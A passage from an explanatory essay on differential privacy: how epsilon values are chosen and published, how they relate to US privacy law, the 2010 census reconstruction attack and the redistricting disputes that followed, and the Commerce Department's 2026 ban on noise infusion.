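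At that value, a single count of patients would be accurate to within about 9 in 95% of cases, which is good enough for most purposes. But a study that searches the whole genome needs many counts. If 1,000 of them share the privacy budget equally, each could be off by about 8,600, in a study of 1,095 people. The method also can't remove the 800-fold difference, which comes from knowing that someone took part. The data holder still has to decide how large an increase in the odds is acceptable, such as a doubling but not a tripling. But patients and ethics boards can argue about a doubling of the odds more easily than about an epsilon of 0.347.

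In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) thinks that critics blame differential privacy for a difficulty that every method shares. Privacy risk is hard to judge in any large dataset, and methods without an epsilon only hide the problem. One such method, k-anonymity, makes each record share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others, but it can fail if a data holder applies it twice to the same data. Cyffers worries that describing the choice of epsilon as unsolvable drives organisations toward such methods.

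Cyffers also argues that the exact value matters less than what it covers and whom people have to trust. Suppose 10,000 people each add Gaussian noise to their data before sending it to a server, with an epsilon of 10. For outsiders who see only the combined result, the epsilon is about 0.1, because everyone's noise adds up. A company could report either number without changing the noise. The critics in Communications of the ACM treat Apple's daily budget as a reason to distrust the method outside its original setting. Cyffers also uses the example, but as a reason to examine what a company counts.

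One of Cyffers's arguments for tolerating large values of epsilon is weaker. An old survey technique has people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 75% of the time, which gives an epsilon of about 1.1. If people instead report their favourite among 3,790 emoji, again truthfully 75% of the time, epsilon is about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that a large epsilon can still leave people with meaningful protection. But suppose an attacker already knows that someone's favourite is one of two emoji and considers them equally likely. If the person reports one of the two, the attacker can be 99.99% sure that it's the true one, a risk that the large epsilon correctly indicates.

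Cyffers considers a somewhat loose conversion into epsilon and delta harmless because, in his view, only the order of magnitude matters. But the conversion can be much looser, as in the census, where the gap between epsilon values of 17.44 and 4.25 corresponds to a factor of about half a million in the odds.

### Publishing the values

In 2016 Dwork and colleagues interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy and found no agreement on how to choose epsilon. One organisation had a total budget of 0.1, which its practitioner called arbitrary, while another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Some people ran simulations until the results were accurate enough for their product. Others started from an earlier system's value and adjusted it to get the same accuracy. Only one approach started from the privacy risk, by estimating how an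 attacker might identify someone and then choosing an epsilon that would prevent it.

Dwork and her co-authors warned that a large epsilon can amount to "privacy theatre", and proposed a public Epsilon Registry where companies would disclose their epsilon and the other choices that determine what it means. For instance, a film service could protect each viewing separately or a person's whole history, and protecting single viewings won't hide a habit of watching pornography. The researchers hoped that disclosure would let practitioners learn from one another and put pressure on companies that offered little protection. They doubted that the market alone would make companies disclose.

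For some years the nearest thing to a registry was a blog page, Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main list includes only projects that have published their parameters and what those parameters protect. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) took up the 2019 proposal in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. OpenDP, a project based at Harvard, now runs a registry and, in its *References and resources*, credits their research with much of the design. It hopes best practices will emerge as entries accumulate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft report on the idea, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Kohli and Mulligan.

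A registry makes epsilon values easier to compare, but it could also spread bad ones. Some of the people in the 2016 interviews had based their choice on someone else's system, and a public list gives people more systems to copy.

In March 2025, NIST also issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST explained that a lack of standards made differential privacy harder to use, and gave the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in the database. The guidelines are meant to help buyers judge such promises. They arrange the factors that a guarantee depends on in a pyramid, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, and cover hazards in implementing differential privacy.

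### Probability ratios and the law

American privacy laws mostly protect people from being identified. The law on student records protects information that would identify a student with "reasonable certainty". Under the health privacy rules, one way to release data requires that the risk of identification be "very small". The law on federal statistics protects anything from which someone could reasonably infer a respondent's identity. None of these laws mentions how much more likely a result may become because of one person's record. Critics of the Census Bureau have argued that the law requires it to prevent re-identification, but not to mask people's characteristics.

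Wood, Nissim, the computer scientist Salil Vadhan and other colleagues answered this objection in the law journal that had published *Fool's Gold*. They explained how differential privacy relates to the main concepts in privacy law. They argue that if a release reveals essentially nothing that depends on a person's own record, it reveals no identifying information specific to her. An attacker who links the release to outside records gains little, because the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. Everyone also gets roughly the protection they would get by opting out, without drawing attention to themselves. They conclude that differential privacy often protects people better than the techniques organisations commonly use to comply with the law.

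Much of this argument depends on the word "essentially", which is accurate only when epsilon is small. The word fits their suggested range of 0.001 to 1, but not Apple's epsilon of 14, and even at 4.25 a person's record could make a considerable difference.

Differential privacy limits how much a belief can change, whereas a phrase like "reasonable certainty" describes how strong the belief is afterwards, and a small epsilon doesn't remove this mismatch. At epsilon 1, someone who was 50% sure can become 73% sure, and someone who was 90% sure can become 96% sure. A court might count only the 96% as reasonable certainty, even though the limit on the change in odds was the same in both cases. It would also have to decide whether a data holder is responsible when the attacker was nearly certain to begin with.

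The primer says it is unclear what identifying a person means when an organisation publishes statistics instead of individual records, and that borderline cases need a lawyer. It calls for more research on how to derive epsilon from a legal requirement. Some laws restrict who may use data and for what purpose, such as those that limit student records to legitimate educational uses, and no value of epsilon can enforce those restrictions. Differential privacy also does not prevent someone from using accurate statistics to discriminate by race or sex.

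Lawmakers could settle some of this by setting a maximum epsilon or a maximum increase in odds, and Dwork and colleagues accept that a regulator might control the choice. Lawmakers would first have to decide which harms count. Hsu and colleagues suggested leaving that question to the legal system, which already decides who is liable when something bad happens.

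## What has the US census shown about the dispute?

The 2020 census was the largest test of these objections. States use its tables to redraw electoral districts, and section 9 of the Census Act bars the Census Bureau from publishing anything that lets someone identify the data a particular person or business supplied. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, in which staff exchanged some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere before computing the tables. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret.

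### The attack on the 2010 tables

For the 2010 census, the Bureau published billions of statistics about 308.7 million people, the situation Dinur and Nissim had warned about. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues attacked the Bureau's own tables. For each census block, the smallest area in the tables, their software searched for a list of residents, each with a sex, age, race and ethnicity, that fitted the published numbers.

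The reconstructed records exactly matched the confidential ones for 46% of the population, or 71% if ages could be off by a year. The team then used block, sex and age to link the records to commercial lists of names and addresses. This gave 138 million apparent identifications, and the team confirmed 52 million of them, about 17% of the population, by checking them against the confidential records. An outsider could not have run that check, so would not have known which 62% of the identifications were wrong.

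The Bureau concluded that swapping no longer protected people well enough. Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau tried several alternatives and chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who work with census data at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they simulated an attacker who guesses at random. A random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. When they also assigned everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity, 40.9% of the guesses matched someone on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

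Guesses often match someone because a block can have many residents. If a block has 100 residents and all 150 combinations of sex and age from 0 to 74 are equally common, a random guess matches at least one resident about 49% of the time. If each resident can be matched only once, about 39% of 100 guesses succeed. The attacker also doesn't have to guess race purely at random, because the published tables show each block's most common race.

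Abowd and his colleagues responded in 2023 with *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They found that when ages are grouped into the bands used in the block tables, only one list of residents fits the tables in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can tell that the reconstruction of these blocks is exact without seeing any confidential file. The blocks contained 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. Guessing the most common answer would be wrong for all of them, but an attacker with good lists of names and addresses could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

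*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, which Dwork wrote the same year with a different group of co-authors, compared a reconstruction attack with a control: guesses based only on the general make-up of the population. The attack did much better. It could also rank its reconstructed records by how likely they were to be real, so an attacker would know which ones to target first.

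In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong* (2024), Ruggles still argued that reconstruction was not a realistic threat, and the exchange ended without agreement. He and Van Riper were right that the 46% and the 52 million are weak evidence of harm without a baseline. But chance can't explain the 3.4 million, even though they are only about 1% of the population.

### Redistricting and Alabama's lawsuit

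For 2020 the Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, but kept state population totals exact. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none were negative and smaller areas added up to larger ones. This adjustment, called post-processing, can introduce bias. Raising negative counts to zero adds fictitious people to empty cells on average. If an ethnic group is absent from most of a county's blocks, the Bureau then has to subtract people from the blocks where the group does live to keep the county's total right.

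In *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021), Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and four co-authors simulated large numbers of possible district maps in several states, using both the original 2010 census figures and a trial version the Census Bureau had made with a total epsilon of 12.2. The trial version systematically undercounted people in precincts that were mixed by race or party, and the resulting biases were hard to predict. Districts with equal populations in the trial figures could also have unequal populations in the original ones, which Kenny and his co-authors thought would probably break the "one person, one vote" rule as courts interpret it.

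Other researchers were less worried. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and two colleagues studied Texas in *Census TopDown* and found that the noise did not threaten balanced districts or the detection of racially polarised voting. In June 2021 the Bureau raised the total epsilon to 19.61, which reduced the noise. In 2024, Kenny and most of his earlier co-authors found in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* that the 2020 method was about as accurate as swapping. The errors from both methods were generally no larger than the census's other errors, though they could matter in places with few people. For comparison, the Bureau's follow-up survey estimated a net undercount of about 5% among Hispanic residents in the 2020 census.

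In March 2021 Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, and 16 other states backed it, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Alabama argued that the law entitled it to real population figures for redistricting. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method, mainly because the Bureau had not yet released the data and nobody could say whether they would harm the state. Alabama dropped the case in September, a few weeks after the data came out, so no court has decided whether differential privacy meets the Census Act's requirements, or whether the Act requires anything like it.

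### When is a good guess a disclosure?

Kenny and his co-authors also questioned whether the noise protected anyone. They predicted voters' race from surnames and addresses, using a standard method that combines how common a surname is in each racial group with that group's share of the local population. They then checked the predictions against North Carolina's voter file, in which people state their own race. The predictions were about as accurate with the noisy census tables as with the original ones, which they took as a limit on the privacy the Bureau's method could offer.

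Dwork and nine other researchers replied within days in a post called *Statistical Inference Is Not a Privacy Violation*. They argued, as in the example of Mary the smoker, that the prediction relies on facts about names and neighbourhoods and would have been the same if the voter had never returned a census form.

For most voters, a prediction of race from surname and location depends very little on their own census form. Suppose a surname is equally common in two racial groups of the same size, and a precinct has 900 residents from one and 100 from the other. A member of the larger group with that surname has a predicted 90% chance of belonging to it, or 89.99% if their own form is left out. But on a block with three residents from one group and one from the other, leaving out a member of the larger group lowers the figure from 75% to 67%. If someone lives alone on a block, an exact table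 reveals that person's answer.

In a 2023 commentary, Kenny and his co-authors conceded that accurate predictions of race don't violate differential privacy. They maintained that such predictions still greatly increase the risk of revealing facts the Bureau meant to protect. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects differential privacy to keep their race secret, but it is a weak reason to prefer swapping, which allows the same predictions.

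Defenders of differential privacy hold that guessing someone's race from the make-up of their block isn't a disclosure. By that standard, many of the 52 million confirmed identifications in the Bureau's early publicity weren't disclosures of race either. The 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours are much better evidence of disclosure.

### Swapping, noisy measurements and trust

The statisticians James Bailie, Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng have shown that the 2010 and 2020 methods differ less in kind than both sides assumed. In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, a series of papers, they prove that a form of swapping close to the 2010 method also satisfies a version of differential privacy, provided that one compares only datasets that agree on every figure the swapping leaves exact. The 2020 method also left some figures exact, such as state populations, so it needs a similar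 but less demanding condition.

They also estimated the effect if the Bureau had used this kind of swapping in 2020. The stated privacy loss would have been lower, but many more figures would have been exact. A smaller epsilon can therefore come with weaker protection, because epsilon doesn't account for what people learn from the exact figures. Abowd and his colleagues reported that even heavier swapping, at about the accuracy of the 2020 tables, did not stop their attack.

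In the *Boston Globe* in May 2021, Dwork, the election lawyer Ruth Greenwood and Gary King proposed that the Bureau address the accuracy problem by also publishing the noisy measurements, the counts after it added noise but before post-processing. Analysts know exactly how the Bureau generated that noise and can correct for it, as with the Facebook data, whereas the effects of post-processing are hard to model. Publishing the measurements would cause no further privacy loss, because the guarantee already covered them. In August the three asked the Bureau to release the file by the end of September.

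The Bureau released the noisy measurements behind the redistricting tables in June 2023, nearly two years after the tables. They helped less than the proposal had suggested. Kenny and his co-authors found in their 2024 paper that the measurements were too noisy to use without a statistical model of the errors, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Post-processing had removed much of that noise, so most users are better off with the adjusted tables, despite the bias that post-processing can cause.

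danah boyd, who studies technology and society, and Jayshree Sarathy thought the quarrel went deeper than accuracy. In *Differential Perspectives*, published in 2022 and based partly on fieldwork, they argued that many users had treated census figures as plain facts. The figures had always contained errors from missed households, filled-in answers and swapping, but users could mostly ignore these. Differential privacy made one source of error public and impossible to overlook. Computer scientists saw this openness as a strength, while many users took it as proof that the Bureau was spoiling good data. boyd and Sarathy concluded that better explanations alone would not restore trust.

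boyd and Sarathy also criticised studies that treated the 2010 tables as the truth. Kenny and his co-authors answered that swapping had not changed the number of people on any block, so the population totals in those tables matched the Bureau's count. They added that people can understand each other and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for privacy. boyd and Sarathy explain why the dispute became so bitter, but some of it was a disagreement about policy.

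### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), requires the agencies to prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. The order does not override any statute, so section 9 of the Census Act still applies.

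The government's reason for the ban is accuracy. The Census Bureau says in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) that noise had led to concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics, and that the order makes accurate information the top priority. The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion too, so the ban rules out swapping, the old method that some critics of the 2020 census wanted back. The ban also covers a simpler kind of noise that, according to EIG's *A new threat to economic data*, the Bureau has used in business statistics for decades.

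The Data Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out in its explainer on the order that a government department can legitimately choose accuracy over privacy. But it adds that the available methods determine what that choice can achieve, and coarsening doesn't guarantee accuracy. A count rounded to the nearest 10 is typically off by about 3, roughly the same as a count with Laplace noise at epsilon 0.5, although rounding has the advantage that its error never exceeds 5. Grouping gives exact figures for larger areas, but a town that needs its own figure has to estimate it.

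### The brewery example

Dwork, Abowd and five colleagues, including Jayshree Sarathy, answered the order in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. They argue that the ban will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. To show that coarsening can fail to protect anyone, they describe a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Exact figures by town and type of business would reveal each firm's size, so the Bureau publishes only totals that combine two firms.

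Employment totals that each combine two firms can together reveal how many people each firm employs. Suppose North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottler. These firms employ 15 people in North Bend and 28 in South Bend. The two breweries employ 30, and the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, employ 18. Adding 30 and 18 gives 48, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and both South Bend firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 20, so the North Bend brewery has 10 employees. The North Bend bottler must then have 5, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottler 8.

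Dwork and her colleagues conclude that the problem "can't be fixed", but the example doesn't support so strong a claim. If the Bureau withheld the public-ownership total, someone could work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 3 and 14 employees. Rounding, which the order permits, would also help. With each total rounded to the nearest 5, the possible range would be 7 to 13. But both repairs remove information, and the census has far more overlapping totals than this county. When Abowd's team tested suppression on the 2010 census, the versions that partly stopped reconstruction ruined the data for redistricting.

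The post also accuses the order's backers of acting from political interest. It cites an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, complains that differential privacy makes it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Publishing data that reveal a person's status would violate the Census Act. At a statistical conference in August, Census officials denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

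Some readers of the post defended the critics of noise. One pointed to Kiryas Joel, a New York village of Hasidic Jews where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans, and complained that nobody can tell whether that count comes from noise or some other error. Aaronson agreed that differential privacy can produce absurd-looking results and said its supporters should explain this better.

### Critics of both, and the data since June

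Opposition to the order is not limited to defenders of differential privacy. The Association of Public Data Users, in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), writes that even critics of the 2020 methods are deeply concerned, though it names none. One likely example is IPUMS, the Minnesota data centre that Ruggles founded and where Van Riper has worked. IPUMS signed a September letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of census users, about the order and the delays that followed, though its signature is weaker evidence than a statement from either man would be.

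Officials confirmed at the August conference that the ban would lead the Bureau to stop publishing some entire datasets, according to attendees' notes reported by Talking Points Memo. One official said that small groups are the hardest to protect and also suffer most from methods of protection. By contrast, BEA, which had been about to adopt noise but switched to grouping and rounding, says these methods let it publish more data. It is probably comparing them with its earlier practice of suppressing figures rather than with what noise would have allowed.

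The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of incomes, housing and other subjects. In August the Census Bureau left the release date of the 2025 one-year estimates open while it assessed the order. It published them on 29 October, in the survey's first release under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The main tables still cover places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000. Neighbourhoods and small towns depend on the five-year estimates, which the Bureau said on 4 December it was working to release in January 2027. It expects the survey to comply fully with the order by 2029.

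No lawsuit against the order seems to have surfaced by early December 2026, although Dwork and her colleagues say that the department skipped legally required procedures. The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd says that the redistricting data need a complete redesign and that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. The administration has also proposed dropping the census questions on race and ethnicity and leaving out noncitizens without green cards, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* (2026). A new president could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but by then the Bureau will have spent years preparing to work without noise.
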